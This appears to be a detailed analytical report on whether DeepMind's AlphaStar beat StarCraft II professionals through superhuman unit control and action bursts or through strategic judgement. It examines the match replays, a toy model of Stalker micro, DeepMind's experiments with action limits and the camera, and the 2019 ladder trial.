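The agents in the ten December games won all of them, so there are no losses to compare with their wins. In each of the five wins over Komincz, AlphaStar had at least one combat peak of about 500 APM or more. Korzekwa calls the lowest of these peaks the smallest that AlphaStar "needed" to win, but it is only the smallest that AlphaStar used. AlphaStar might have won some of the same fights at 350 APM, perhaps because it already had the bigger army or had caught Komincz in a bad position, and a replay can't show how those fights would have gone.

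Korzekwa also ran an informal survey soon after the matches and got 20 usable responses, mostly from friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group. Everyone who answered thought that control of units in combat had been important. They rated AlphaStar's peak APM and its freedom from the camera highest among twelve possible factors in the result against Komincz. The respondents rated their own knowledge of StarCraft II at 4.6 out of 10 on average, so the survey is better evidence of how people saw the matches than of why AlphaStar won.

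Two posters in the discussion under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1* disagreed about whether AlphaStar was also better at judging which fights to take. One argued that Wünsch and Komincz had repeatedly misjudged their chances in battle, while AlphaStar knew when to attack and when it had enough to defend. The other replied that the replays suggested otherwise. StarCraft II lets people take over both armies from any point in a replay, and this poster claimed that when two equally skilled players did so at the start of these fights, the human's army usually proved better, which would mean that AlphaStar attacked because it could win with the worse army.

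The reply included no figures, so it is only a lead, but the method is sensible because it keeps the armies the same and changes only who controls them. If the poster is right, AlphaStar judged its attacks well, but they depended on its speed and would have been blunders for a player of ordinary speed.

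## How unit control made mass Stalkers a winning army

AlphaStar's fourth game against Komincz is the clearest example of an attack that would have been a blunder for a slower player. AlphaStar attacked with an army of mostly Stalkers. Komincz had built Immortals, the standard counter to Stalkers, and would normally have won the battle. But AlphaStar destroyed all of his Immortals and won the game.

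### Stalkers against Immortals

The Stalker is one of the first combat units a Protoss player can build. It can hit both ground and air targets, so it is useful in almost any army. The Immortal is slower, but its gun does extra damage to armoured units such as the Stalker, and it has a barrier that briefly absorbs damage. Irpan, a machine-learning specialist who used to follow professional StarCraft, wrote after the matches that Stalkers have always been a core Protoss unit but that Immortals eventually counter them. A player with many Stalkers is therefore supposed to win early or switch to better units.

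AlphaStar kept using Stalkers. It split them into three groups that attacked Komincz's army from different sides, repeatedly firing and pulling back until no Immortals were left. According to one viewer, the fight covered three screens. AlphaStar could see all three at once, while Komincz could see only one at a time.

Attacking from three sides helps even if the units have no special abilities. If Komincz chased one group with his Immortals, that group could retreat while the other two kept shooting. If he divided his Immortals, each part was weaker.

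Blink also let AlphaStar teleport a Stalker out of range when it was close to death, so the Immortals had to start again on a fresh target. Protoss shields recharge away from combat, so a rescued Stalker could return with some of its shields restored.

Professionals also use Blink this way, but usually with fewer Stalkers and in one place. A commenter in the Reddit Q&A thought Komincz could have Blinked ten groups of Stalkers about as quickly as AlphaStar did, but could not have picked the right ones out of a large clump as precisely.

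Another commenter recalled that the presenters and the audience were shocked and agreed that no human player could do what they were watching. Irpan said AlphaStar sometimes seemed to build Stalkers "in pure defiance of common sense" and win anyway because it used Blink so well.

### A toy model of rescuing damaged units

Simple arithmetic shows why rescuing damaged units is so valuable. The model below is this report's own illustration and leaves out most of the game.

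Ten identical Stalkers face an enemy that shoots them one at a time and needs one round to kill each. Every surviving Stalker deals one point of damage per round. If the player can't rescue any of them, ten Stalkers fire in the first round, nine in the second, and so on down to one. Together they deal 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 points of damage.

If the player pulls each Stalker back just before it dies, it can keep firing from behind the others. The enemy still needs ten rounds to wear down all ten, but all ten fire in every round and deal a total of 100 points of damage, 82% more than they would without retreating.

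A player who can rescue only some of the Stalkers gets a total in between, and it depends heavily on which ones they rescue. Rescuing the first Stalker adds nine points because it keeps firing for nine more rounds. Rescuing the second adds eight, and rescuing the tenth adds nothing because the fight is over.

If the enemy first kills the Stalkers that can't be rescued, a player who can save *k* out of *n* deals *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 points. With ten Stalkers and five rescues, the total is 55 + 10 = 65, so rescuing half the Stalkers produces less than a quarter of the gain from rescuing all ten. If the player instead rescues the first five Stalkers to come under fire, the total is 90.

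| Stalkers rescued | Damage dealt | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0% |
| The last five to come under fire | 65 | 22% |
| Every second one | 75 | 44% |
| The first five to come under fire | 90 | 78% |
| All ten | 100 | 100% |

An action limit can therefore remove most of this tactic's value if the agent has already used up its actions when the fight starts, because it then misses the most valuable rescues. The agent keeps most of the benefit if it saves its actions for the opening seconds, and Korzekwa thought that AlphaStar did save many of its allowed actions for critical moments.

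The number of rescues also depends on how many orders each one takes. If each takes two, one to Blink away and one to return to the fight, the January limit of 50 actions in five seconds would allow 25 rescues, and the October limit of 22 would allow 11. Eleven rescues are enough for all ten Stalkers in the model, but they would use all 22 actions, leaving none for choosing targets, moving the camera or running two other groups. The October limit would therefore have hurt a large attack on three fronts much more than a small skirmish.

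The model overestimates the Stalkers in some ways. A Stalker that Blinks away stops shooting for a moment, and Blink takes several seconds to recharge, so the player can't keep rescuing the same one. Several Immortals firing together may also kill a healthy Stalker almost instantly. One player in the Reddit discussion said this was why no amount of control could save Stalkers without Blink against four to six Immortals. To survive, the Stalkers had to stay out of range between attacks and keep the Immortals from all firing at the same target.

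In another way, the model understates the advantage, because it holds the enemy's fire constant. In a real battle, extra damage kills enemy units sooner, so they do less damage in return, and a small early lead can grow quickly.

A viewer on a StarCraft forum guessed that AlphaStar's control was worth 10 to 20% more units. In the model, eleven Stalkers without rescues deal 66 points and twelve deal 78. Ten Stalkers with five rescues deal about as much, as long as those aren't the first five. The guess is at least plausible, although AlphaStar's advantage in the fourth game may have been larger.

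### How control changes the best army

In game theory, a player's best response is the strategy that does best against the opponent's strategy. In StarCraft, the best response also depends on which strategies the player can physically carry out.

Suppose defeating Komincz's Immortals takes 80 points of damage. Ten Stalkers deal 55 without rescues, so building them is a mistake. If the player rescues every second Stalker, the ten deal 75 and still lose. If the player rescues the first five, they deal 90 and win. The resources spent and the enemy army are the same in each case, but building Stalkers becomes a good choice once the player's control is good enough.

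Strong unit control also affects whether a player should invest in better technology. The investment brings stronger units later, but until then the player has a smaller army than an opponent who kept building Stalkers. A professional usually has to make it because the Stalkers will stop winning. If good control keeps them winning, the investment mostly wastes time and resources.

Scouting loses value for a similar reason. Human players scout partly to decide which army to build. If ten well-controlled Stalkers beat every army the opponent is likely to have, the player would build them whatever the scout found. Mixing units also becomes less useful, since players do it largely to cover each type's weaknesses.

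The January version also had less need to scout because it received so much information without effort. Irpan describes a game in which Komincz sent in cloaked soldiers called Dark Templars. AlphaStar started building detectors as soon as the Dark Templars came within its units' vision. It could prepare late because it noticed the threat immediately.

AlphaStar had trained only against other agents, which presumably had the same action limits and the same exact control. A poster on the StarCraft forum pointed out that AlphaStar therefore couldn't have learned that people control Stalkers less well than it does. The poster expected it to be too cautious against a human with a Stalker army, because it would overestimate what the human could do with them.

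So AlphaStar's use of Stalkers cannot have been a response to Komincz's slower play. Stalkers must have done well even against agents with superb control of their own armies. The likely reason is that good control helps Stalkers more than it helps Immortals, which can't Blink and are slower to retreat. When both sides become faster and more exact, Stalkers should therefore improve relative to Immortals.

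DeepMind's chart of the units its agents built during training gives this some support, because Stalkers and Zealots, the basic Protoss infantry, made up most of the armies. But as Irpan notes, these are the first combat units a player can build, and any strategy needs some of them for defence. A high count therefore does not show that an agent relied on them to win.

### Komincz's verdict

When somebody in the Reddit session asked Komincz whether AlphaStar had won through decisions or mechanics, he chose mechanics. He said that unit control was clearly the best part of its game, and that AlphaStar had won whenever the two armies were of similar size. He did not remember many moments when a crucial decision had settled a game.

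He thought the worst part of AlphaStar's play was that it persistently avoided advancing its technology. It relied so heavily on basic units to win that it hardly built anything else. We would expect this from an agent that could get unusually good results from basic units, but an agent that had failed to learn how to use advanced ones would play in much the same way.

Komincz's opinion deserves a lot of weight because he was one of the few people who had played against AlphaStar, and he knew Protoss far better than most of AlphaStar's critics did. But he had played only six games, each against a different agent. A losing player may also find it easier to blame the loss on an opponent's inhuman unit control than on its better judgement.

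But he also praised AlphaStar in DeepMind's announcement for using "different strategies across almost every game" and for its surprisingly human style. On Reddit he said that his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage. When he saw it preparing to produce many soldiers early, with little sign of better technology, he expected an attack that would end the game within a minute, so he defended too heavily and neglected his economy.

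That attack was often less committed than he feared. Komincz explained that an early attack between human players is usually the whole plan, and the attacker is in trouble if it fails. AlphaStar always kept an economy that would let it continue, so a guess that was sensible against humans hurt Komincz here.

### The exhibition game

The December agents tended to keep building workers after most professionals would have stopped, and Komincz borrowed this idea when he played the camera prototype.

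Early in the game, the prototype attacked Komincz's workers with Oracles, flying units that are good at killing workers. Viewers who studied the game thought the prototype was ahead after the attack, and one noted that it had three bases to Komincz's two at around the eight-minute mark.

Komincz then loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and flew them to the edge of AlphaStar's base. He dropped them off to attack and picked them up when AlphaStar's army arrived. He did this repeatedly, and each time AlphaStar brought its whole army home to deal with one transport.

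A human player would probably have left a few Stalkers in the base and sent the rest to attack Komincz, or built a Phoenix, a flying unit that can shoot down a Warp Prism. A commenter on Korzekwa's article complained that AlphaStar instead followed the Warp Prism with three Oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units.

All this walking back and forth gave Komincz time to build a large force of Immortals and improve its weapons. AlphaStar stayed with basic units and, according to the same viewer who counted the bases, had no weapon upgrades. When Komincz attacked, his Immortals beat the Stalkers. One player pointed out that AlphaStar did not have a large group of Stalkers with Blink this time. In the toy model, it was much closer to 55 points than to 100.

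That leaves Korzekwa's three possible explanations: the camera, the shorter training and a flaw shared with the earlier agents.

The camera used up actions and also forced the prototype to remember what was happening off screen. An agent that does this badly might keep its army together and bring all of it back whenever something goes wrong at home. One viewer, however, argued that AlphaStar kept responding to the Warp Prism as it appeared and disappeared at the edge of AlphaStar's vision. The viewer thought AlphaStar seemed to see the threat well enough but not to understand it.

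The evidence for the training explanation comes from AlphaStar's training games. The prototype had trained for about as long as the agents that beat Wünsch, and Korzekwa found that those agents lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat Komincz. An extra week of training could evidently make a large difference. But these games were between agents, and playing more of them would not necessarily have taught the prototype to handle this raid.

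That is also the main argument for the third explanation. An agent learns to defend against tactics that other agents use. If no agent had flown two Immortals in and out of a base like this, even the strongest December agent might have responded just as badly. DeepMind reported that the camera agent had almost caught up with an agent on the raw interface, with an internal rating above 7,000 MMR. This rating can't rule out such a flaw, because a weakness doesn't lower an agent's rating if its opponents haven't learned to exploit it.

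In the fifth December game, AlphaStar built a Phoenix that stopped Komincz from using his Warp Prism, according to a fan who had watched the replay several times. This is slight evidence that not all the agents were vulnerable to repeated raids. The agent may have planned to build the Phoenix anyway, so the game doesn't prove that it would have handled such raids, but it did have the right unit when it needed it.

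David Silver wrote on Reddit that it was hard to say why AlphaStar had won or lost any individual game. He said Komincz had played an amazing game and seemed to have found a weakness, but that the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents the agent had met could each have been responsible.

It seems right not to conclude from one defeat that the camera mattered, but the same caution applies to the ten wins. DeepMind had based its claim about better decisions partly on the camera agent's high rating. That rating came from games between agents, so it doesn't establish that the camera didn't matter against people.

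### The case for AlphaStar's judgement

Winning a battle takes good decisions as well as speed, including which Stalkers to pull back, which Immortal to shoot and when to retreat. Irpan describes micro as a rapid series of such decisions, based on who has the better position, which units are nearby and where the rest of the enemy's army might be. He was impressed by how well AlphaStar judged when to advance and when to retreat, and said this made him less bothered by its speed.

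One viewer, who described himself as a fairly good player, said AlphaStar picked the right units to attack first and dealt well with the Immortal's barrier. Another said it ran straight into Komincz's army, killed one valuable unit and left at once, where a person would have hesitated over whether to commit to the fight.

These decisions are hard to separate from execution, though. Running into an enemy army to kill one unit is a good idea only if most of the attackers get out alive. The presenters repeatedly noted that AlphaStar readily fought its way up ramps and through narrow passages, where armies usually get trapped. One player attributed this to its exact information about how far away the enemy was. Wünsch, however, considered its disregard for the danger of such places one of its weaknesses.

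AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers is better evidence of strategic skill than its Stalker control, because a person can copy it. Professionals usually stop earlier, since each worker added to a crowded base gathers less than the last, and the cost delays the second base. Irpan thought the extra workers were still reasonable because they could replace those lost in raids. DeepMind reported that the habit emerged later in training, after the agents gave up the risky early attacks they had favoured at first.

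Komincz tried building spare workers, as AlphaStar did, on a live broadcast, and he hoped it would be the first thing he had learned from AlphaStar. He had not yet tested it against very good Protoss players. A forum poster warned against copying one habit without the rest of AlphaStar's style. If an agent's Stalkers are so good that opponents can only win by killing its workers, spare workers are worth more to that agent than to a person.

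AlphaStar also used other units and strategies, so massing Stalkers and clicking faster don't fully explain its wins. Against Wünsch, it won one game with a quick attack from a single base, another with Carriers (large, expensive warships) and a third with a huge number of Disruptors, which fire slow, explosive shots. Against Komincz, it used Phoenixes alongside Stalkers in the second game. In the fifth, it secretly built production buildings near his base so that its units did not have far to travel.

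But a different agent played each game, and DeepMind had rewarded some of them for using particular units. According to Vinyals, the agent that tended to build Disruptors received double the usual reward for a win if it had built at least one in that game. Its unusual army is evidence that AlphaStar could learn to win with Disruptors when DeepMind rewarded it for building them, but little evidence of whether it would have chosen them otherwise.

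A better test of strategic judgement is whether a single agent changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected. Silver said many agents in the league did switch units in response to what they saw. But after watching all ten December replays, Wünsch and Komincz still regarded AlphaStar's choice of units as a weak point.

AlphaStar's unfamiliar strategies may have helped it even where they weren't especially good. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, AI researcher Vanessa Volz pointed to its unusual numbers of Stalkers and workers, which the professionals didn't know how to counter. She thought it was unclear whether this was "out-thinking or rather out-surprising the human player". Fortune (2019) quoted a Twitter user who similarly defended Komincz, telling his critics that an opponent like AlphaStar was very difficult to play against.

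Volz's point fits Komincz's account of defending against attacks that never quite came. It also weakens the argument that AlphaStar won because of its speed, since a slower AlphaStar would still have surprised him. Unlike superhuman control, however, surprise should become less of an advantage as people study the replays and get more practice.

The fourth game is therefore good evidence that a normally poor army won because of unit control, but the ten games don't show that AlphaStar could win only this way. Irpan suggested tightening the action limits, perhaps with an additional limit over a single second, to see what happened. He reasoned that if relying on Stalker control kept AlphaStar from learning stronger strategies, tighter limits should force it to learn something new.

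## Experiments that varied the action limit and the camera

For the Nature paper, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind ran an experiment much like the one Irpan had suggested. They compared seven versions of the October agent that differed only in how many actions they could take. The version with no limit did worse than the version with the standard limit, and slightly worse than one with a quarter of the standard limit.

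### Seven limits on one agent

DeepMind kept this experiment much smaller than its full training run. Every agent played Protoss against Protoss on a single map and trained for 10 billion steps, where a step is one observation of the game and the action chosen after it. The league contained only main agents, without exploiters. Each agent played half of its training games against its current self and half against past versions. Among the past versions, it played most often against those it found hardest to beat.

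The researchers rated each agent by running 11,000 full games against a fixed group of opponents. Some opponents followed 17 strategies that DeepMind had picked by hand, such as building flying units early. The others were 40 early, fairly weak Protoss agents from the full league. The ratings use an Elo scale on which a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Share of the October limit | Actions allowed in five seconds | Elo | Standard agent's expected win rate against it |
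|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 73% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 58% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% (standard) | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 58% |
| No limit | Any number | 1,392 | 59% |

The last column comes from the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their ratings. An agent rated *r*₁ beats an agent rated *r*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂) / 400)).

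The standard agent leads the unlimited one by 148 rating points. The paper's formula, 1/(1 + exp(−148/400)), predicts that the standard agent would win about 59% of their games. The chess formula, which has 10 in place of *e*, would give 70%, and the paper's approximation based on the normal distribution gives 64%. These figures are all rough, and the paper's first formula even implies that the bot that never acts would beat the standard agent in about one game out of 50.

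Halving AlphaStar's limit from 22 actions in five seconds to 11 lowered its rating by only four points. If the 11,000 test games were independent and fairly even, chance alone would typically shift a rating by about eight points, so the experiment found no measurable difference between the two limits. Vinyals and colleagues write that reducing APM "substantially reduces performance", which is true at a tenth of the limit and, to a lesser degree, at a quarter.

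This is surprising because 11 actions in five seconds is only 132 a minute, and the October version observed the game about 160 times a minute on average. Unless many of the half-speed agent's commands were duplicates, it probably had to give up actions throughout the game, not just in battles.

The agent at a tenth of the limit could take only about 26 actions a minute, but its rating of 1,145 was still well above the supervised agent's 936 and the built-in "elite" opponent's 603. Reinforcement learning must have taught it something besides fast clicking. It may have learned, in part, to get more out of each command, since one action could still direct any set of units.

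An agent at 200% of the standard limit could take 44 actions in five seconds, close to the 50 that DeepMind allowed in January. Comparing it with the standard agent is the closest thing to a controlled test of the two burst limits, and the standard agent did better despite its tighter limit.

The percentages may cover more than one rule, though. The Nature paper describes only the five-second window, but in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals said that DeepMind also used longer windows "just to ensure the average action rate is also reasonable". The article doesn't quote him giving any values. The October agent's limit over a minute may therefore have been lower than the 264 actions that the five-second rule implies, and the 200% agent's limits over the longer windows may have been doubled too.

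The paper gives one rating for each setting and does not mention repeated training runs. Two agents trained in the same way can differ in strength because chance events early in training affect what they learn later, and playing more test games doesn't remove this error. The two fastest agents had similar ratings, as did the agents at 50% and 100%, which is somewhat reassuring, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the 148-point gap.

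### Why more speed led to a lower rating

An agent without an action limit can do everything a limited agent can, including play at the same pace, so its best possible play must be at least as good. If the unlimited agent scored lower, either it had learned less or what it had learned did not suit the test, so the result can't show that speed is useless in StarCraft.

Vinyals and colleagues did not expect the result. They suggest that the faster agent possibly "spends more effort on refining micro-tactics than on learning diverse strategies".

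This guess is reasonable because training immediately rewards an agent for winning a few more games by moving its Stalkers slightly better, whereas an unfamiliar army loses games at first. With an action limit, the easy improvements in micro run out sooner, so the agent may have more to gain from trying something else. The choice of test opponents also fits this explanation, since an agent with a narrow range of strategies would probably struggle against 17 deliberately different opponents.

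But DeepMind did not measure strategy in this comparison and reported only a rating for each agent. It could have checked its guess fairly easily, because other parts of the same paper chart the units that agents built. If the guess is right, a chart for the unlimited agent should show fewer kinds of unit, and probably more units of the kinds that benefit most from good control. The paper has no such chart for any of the seven agents.

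The choice of test opponents may also have hurt the fast agents. The 40 league agents had trained under the standard limit, and the others presumably had too, but the unlimited agent had trained only against unlimited versions of itself. It may have learned to guard against attacks that slower opponents could not carry out, or to neglect defences its usual opponents never tested.

However, the unlimited agent presumably kept its speed advantage in the test games. The half-speed agent faced test opponents that could act twice as fast as any it had met in training, yet it lost only four points. A mismatch in speed therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, unless it hurts fast agents much more than slow ones.

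Another possibility, which Vinyals and colleagues don't discuss, is that the faster agents played fewer training games. DeepMind gave every agent the same number of steps, and an agent that chooses shorter waits between looks uses more of them per game. At the October version's average wait of 370 milliseconds, a ten-minute game takes about 1,600 steps, so 10 billion steps cover roughly six million games. An agent that waited half as long would play about three million.

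This is an inference, but the ratings allow a rough check of whether the effect could be large enough. Reinforcement learning raised the standard agent 604 points above the supervised agent and the unlimited agent 456 points, about three-quarters as much. If the gain were proportional to the number of games, playing a quarter fewer games would explain the difference. The unlimited agent's average wait would then have been about 280 milliseconds instead of 370. Gains usually slow as training continues, so the real shortfall in games would have to be larger, though not necessarily enormous.

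This explanation is also open to doubt. The human prior presumably discouraged waits much shorter than a person's, so the unlimited agent may not have sped up much. The action limit restricted how often an agent could send commands to the game, not how often it could observe the game, so a limited agent could have used just as many steps while the system blocked some of its actions. Vinyals and colleagues report neither the average wait nor the number of games for the seven agents. Without those figures, a shortage of games is about as plausible as their own explanation.

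### What a longer run could change

DeepMind's training system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent. At that rate, 10 billion steps take about 2.3 days, while the full training run lasted 44 days. The seven ratings therefore measure the agents' strength after about a twentieth of the training that the October version received.

If the unlimited agent had only played too few games, it should catch up as the standard agent's progress slows, and it might then overtake the standard agent because it has more options. The same could happen if DeepMind's guess is right and the unlimited agent eventually runs out of ways to improve its micro.

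But more training could also leave the unlimited agent stuck with an army that wins only because the agent controls it so well, like the Stalkers in AlphaStar's fourth game against Komincz. As the agent gets better at controlling that army, any new army has to perform better to win more games than the old one.

Adding exploiters to the league might have pushed even an agent with no action limit towards more varied play, because an exploiter can punish an opponent that relies on one plan. Adding both kinds raised the standard agent from 1,540 to 1,824 in the same number of steps, a gain almost twice as large as the loss from removing the limit. DeepMind did not report a test that combined a full league with an unlimited agent.

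Repeating the experiment while recording units, games and waits would answer most of these questions. Other researchers could at least try it on a smaller scale. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) describes a reduced version of the program that Liu, Wang and colleagues built from the Nature paper and its pseudocode.

### Whether copied clicking forced DeepMind to loosen the limit

During the Reddit session in January, a commenter suggested training an agent at only about 100 APM, so that it would have to make up for weaker micro with better tactics. Vinyals answered that DeepMind had trained agents with very low APM in the early days, "but they did not micro at all". He didn't say how low the limits were.

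Pietikäinen used this remark to support a hypothesis about the January limit. He suggested that under a tight limit, the pointless clicks AlphaStar had copied from people used up so much of the allowance that the agent could not learn to control units in combat. In his account, DeepMind therefore loosened the limit, which let the trained agent make superhuman bursts of useful actions.

A commenter on Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* objected to the hypothesis, noting that Pietikäinen himself had called parts of his essay speculation. The commenter also saw a contradiction in claiming both that AlphaStar had deeply learned to spam clicks and that it did no micro under a low limit. Another replied that these were two stages of development, and that the early agents failed to learn micro under a tight limit while the later ones learned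 it under a looser limit that DeepMind never tightened again.

The reply removes the contradiction, but a reader in another online discussion of the essay raised a better objection. A click can't be both pointless and effective. If AlphaStar was still spamming during its bursts, its high APM exaggerated its advantage, and if the bursts consisted of useful commands, it had at least partly overcome the habit. The hypothesis works only if the agent needed extra actions for pointless clicks early in training and later learned to use them for useful commands. That could have happened, but this reader understood Pietikäinen to be arguing that AlphaStar never lost the habit.

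Vinyals's remark also has a simpler explanation. An agent limited to two actions every five seconds can rescue perhaps one Stalker in that time, and only by neglecting its base. It is probably better off using those actions on workers and buildings, so it might give up micro under such a low limit even if it had never copied pointless clicks.

A second experiment in the Nature paper tests part of the hypothesis. Vinyals and colleagues had the supervised agent, which had learned only by imitating people, play against itself under limits ranging from zero to twice the standard. They report that the standard limit did not affect its performance. If copied clicks used up an agent's allowance, this agent should have performed much worse under that limit.

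The October rule doesn't count duplicate actions, and many pointless clicks are duplicates. So although the experiment shows that an agent can imitate people and still play normally under the October limit, it doesn't show that the same was true in January, when Vinyals mentioned no exemption for duplicates. DeepMind may have introduced the exemption to deal with the problem that Pietikäinen described, since it allowed a much tighter limit on useful actions without penalising the agent for repeated clicks it had copied from people.

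Reinforcement learning should also help an agent drop pointless clicks when the limit is tight, because each one then takes the place of a useful action, whereas under a loose limit they do almost no harm. The human prior instead encourages the agent to keep them, and Silver said on Reddit that the January agents had a similar incentive to keep trying human-like behaviour. In the October experiment, however, the half-speed agent learned to play as well as the standard one despite starting from imitation.

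Pietikäinen's hypothesis that imitation learning doesn't work with tight action limits is therefore wrong in general. It could still explain why DeepMind chose such a loose limit in January, but there is little direct evidence for that. DeepMind may instead have confused the game's APM count with the number of agent actions.

### The camera comparisons and DeepMind's claim

DeepMind based its January claim about click rate partly on an experiment that changed only what the agent could see. After the December matches, it trained two new agents against the existing league for seven days. One used the raw interface, while the other had to move a camera and could see and target only what was in view. Both passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, with the camera agent slightly behind.

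From its results, DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten Wünsch and Komincz through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making, rather than superior click-rate". It also ruled out faster reactions and the raw interface as explanations. But the two-agent comparison could only address the interface:

| | January action limits | Tighter action limits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw interface | Above 7,000 MMR | No result reported |
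| Camera interface | Above 7,000 MMR, slightly lower | No result reported |

To learn how much click rate mattered, DeepMind needed to compare agents across a row of this table, but it had only compared them down one column. Both new agents could still make fast, exact bursts of actions. If AlphaStar's whole advantage over professionals came from those bursts, both agents would be strong, and adding a camera might make little difference. The two ratings could look the same if the advantage came entirely from good judgement, so the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. For the same reason, it could not show how much reaction times mattered.

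The internal ratings also came from games between agents that presumably all had the same action limits, so none of them faced a mechanically slower opponent. DeepMind's other evidence about click rate was average actions per minute (APM), which doesn't show short bursts of fast clicking.

The Nature paper by Vinyals and colleagues suggests that even the camera mattered more than the January comparison implied. Against the built-in elite opponent, a supervised agent without a camera won 96% of its games and one with a camera won 87%, so the camera roughly tripled the loss rate.

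The same two percentages appear elsewhere in the paper for a different comparison, in which extra training on games won by very strong players raised a supervised agent's win rate against the same opponent from 87% to 96%. This could be a coincidence, or the two comparisons could share some results. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain why the figures are the same, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact size of the camera's effect.

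The supervised agent probably lost more games with the camera because it missed things that were off screen or was bad at choosing where to look. It's less likely that camera movements used up its actions, since the standard limit had no effect on its performance and it should have had actions to spare. Reinforcement learning could improve both its awareness of things off screen and its choice of where to look, which might explain why the two January agents were so close. But the October camera let the agent give most orders off screen. The January camera was stricter, so a larger loss in January would have been less surprising.

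The experiment with seven action limits is a much better test of DeepMind's claim because it changed the action rate but not the camera view. Its results came after the claim and give it some support. An agent trained with half the standard allowance was about as strong as one with the full allowance, so AlphaStar's training method could produce good play without very fast bursts.

But each of those agents had trained under its own limit. The January agents had learned to fight with up to 50 actions in five seconds, and their choice of army may have depended on it. An agent trained under a stricter limit may build different units from one that has the limit imposed after training. DeepMind could have tested this by imposing the October limit on the January agents, without retraining them, and having them play people again. Even games against unrestricted copies of themselves would have helped,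 and DeepMind ran a similar test on the supervised agent. Neither the January announcement nor the Nature paper reports such a test for the agents that beat Wünsch and Komincz.

One commenter in the Reddit session wrote that DeepMind would convince the StarCraft community only by beating professionals with an agent whose speed and unit control were objectively worse than theirs.

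## The ladder trial under the tighter limits

DeepMind tested the October version against people in the summer of 2019, on the European server of Battle.net, Blizzard's online gaming platform. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races, and its peak action rate on the game's own counter was lower than people's. No agent with the January limits played on the ladder, so the trial doesn't show how much the tighter limits weakened AlphaStar.

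### How DeepMind ran the trial

AlphaStar played only people who had opted in, which most players did, according to Vinyals and colleagues. It used anonymous accounts, and Blizzard's usual matchmaking system chose its opponents. AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps in Blizzard's rotation. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the maps that remained from the old selection instead of retraining the agents. Human players can also exclude maps, as long as they keep at least four.

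DeepMind tested an agent for each race at three points in its training, for a total of 360 games:

| Stage | League training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 30 | Average of 3,699 MMR, top 16% of players |
| Midpoint | 27 days | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | 30 | Top 0.15% on average |

The midpoint run ended early because players found AlphaStar's accounts. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some players noticed three accounts had played the same number of games over a similar period. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agents lost their anonymity after 50 games and that DeepMind stopped the run while the agents' ratings were still rising. The midpoint result therefore probably understates how good those agents were.

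Scientific American reported that replays from these accounts also showed actions that would be extremely hard or impossible for a person. The article does not describe the actions, which may have had little to do with speed. Korzekwa noticed that the suspected AlphaStar accounts never used control groups, which as far as he knew was unheard of among strong players. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, noticed odd behaviour near the end of a game he won against AlphaStar, but worked out what he had been playing only when he watched the replay.

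For the final run, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly. It could no longer use the rating that Battle.net shows for each account, so it calculated the agents' ratings from Blizzard's own formula. If AlphaStar has rating *r* and its opponent has rating *s*, the probability that AlphaStar wins is about

Φ((*r* − *s*) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. DeepMind chose the value of *r* that made the actual wins and losses most likely. As a check, it applied the method to Wünsch's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, while Battle.net gave an average of 6,336.

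### The ratings

AlphaStar won 61 of its last 90 games:

| AlphaStar's race | MMR | Ranked above | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

DeepMind summarised this as better than 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The Terran and Zerg agents won the same number of games but have different ratings because the Terran agent met stronger opponents. Under the rating formula, an agent that wins 60% of its games is rated about 144 points above its typical opponent. That puts the Terran agent's opponents at roughly 5,900 and the Zerg agent's at roughly 5,700.

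By the same formula, chance alone would typically shift these 30-game ratings by 130 to 155 points, so the Protoss agent's 227-point lead over the Terran agent could easily be luck. Vinyals and colleagues say Blizzard and professional players considered 60 games enough to bring the uncertainty below 50 points. This seems optimistic, since the formula gives a standard error of about 90 points even for 60 evenly matched games.

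The Zerg agent was also close to the cutoff for Grandmaster, which has 200 places in each region. It was rated above 99.76% of 90,000 players, so about 216 players were ahead of it. The Protoss agent had about 63 players ahead of it, so its place in Grandmaster looks much safer.

The average rating rose by more than 2,300 points between the supervised stage and the final one. The action limit was presumably the same at every stage, so the agents improved without being allowed more actions. Reinforcement learning may still have taught them to use more of their allowed actions in fights.

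### Speed on the ladder

Vinyals and colleagues also published the effective actions per minute (EPM) that the game recorded for AlphaStar and human players. Only one reading in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile.

| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
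| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average action rate was 3 to 13% higher than the humans', but its 99.9th percentile was 27 to 48% lower. In January, its average had been lower than the two professionals', but its bursts were sometimes faster. The January averages were measured in APM, so they can't be compared directly with these figures.

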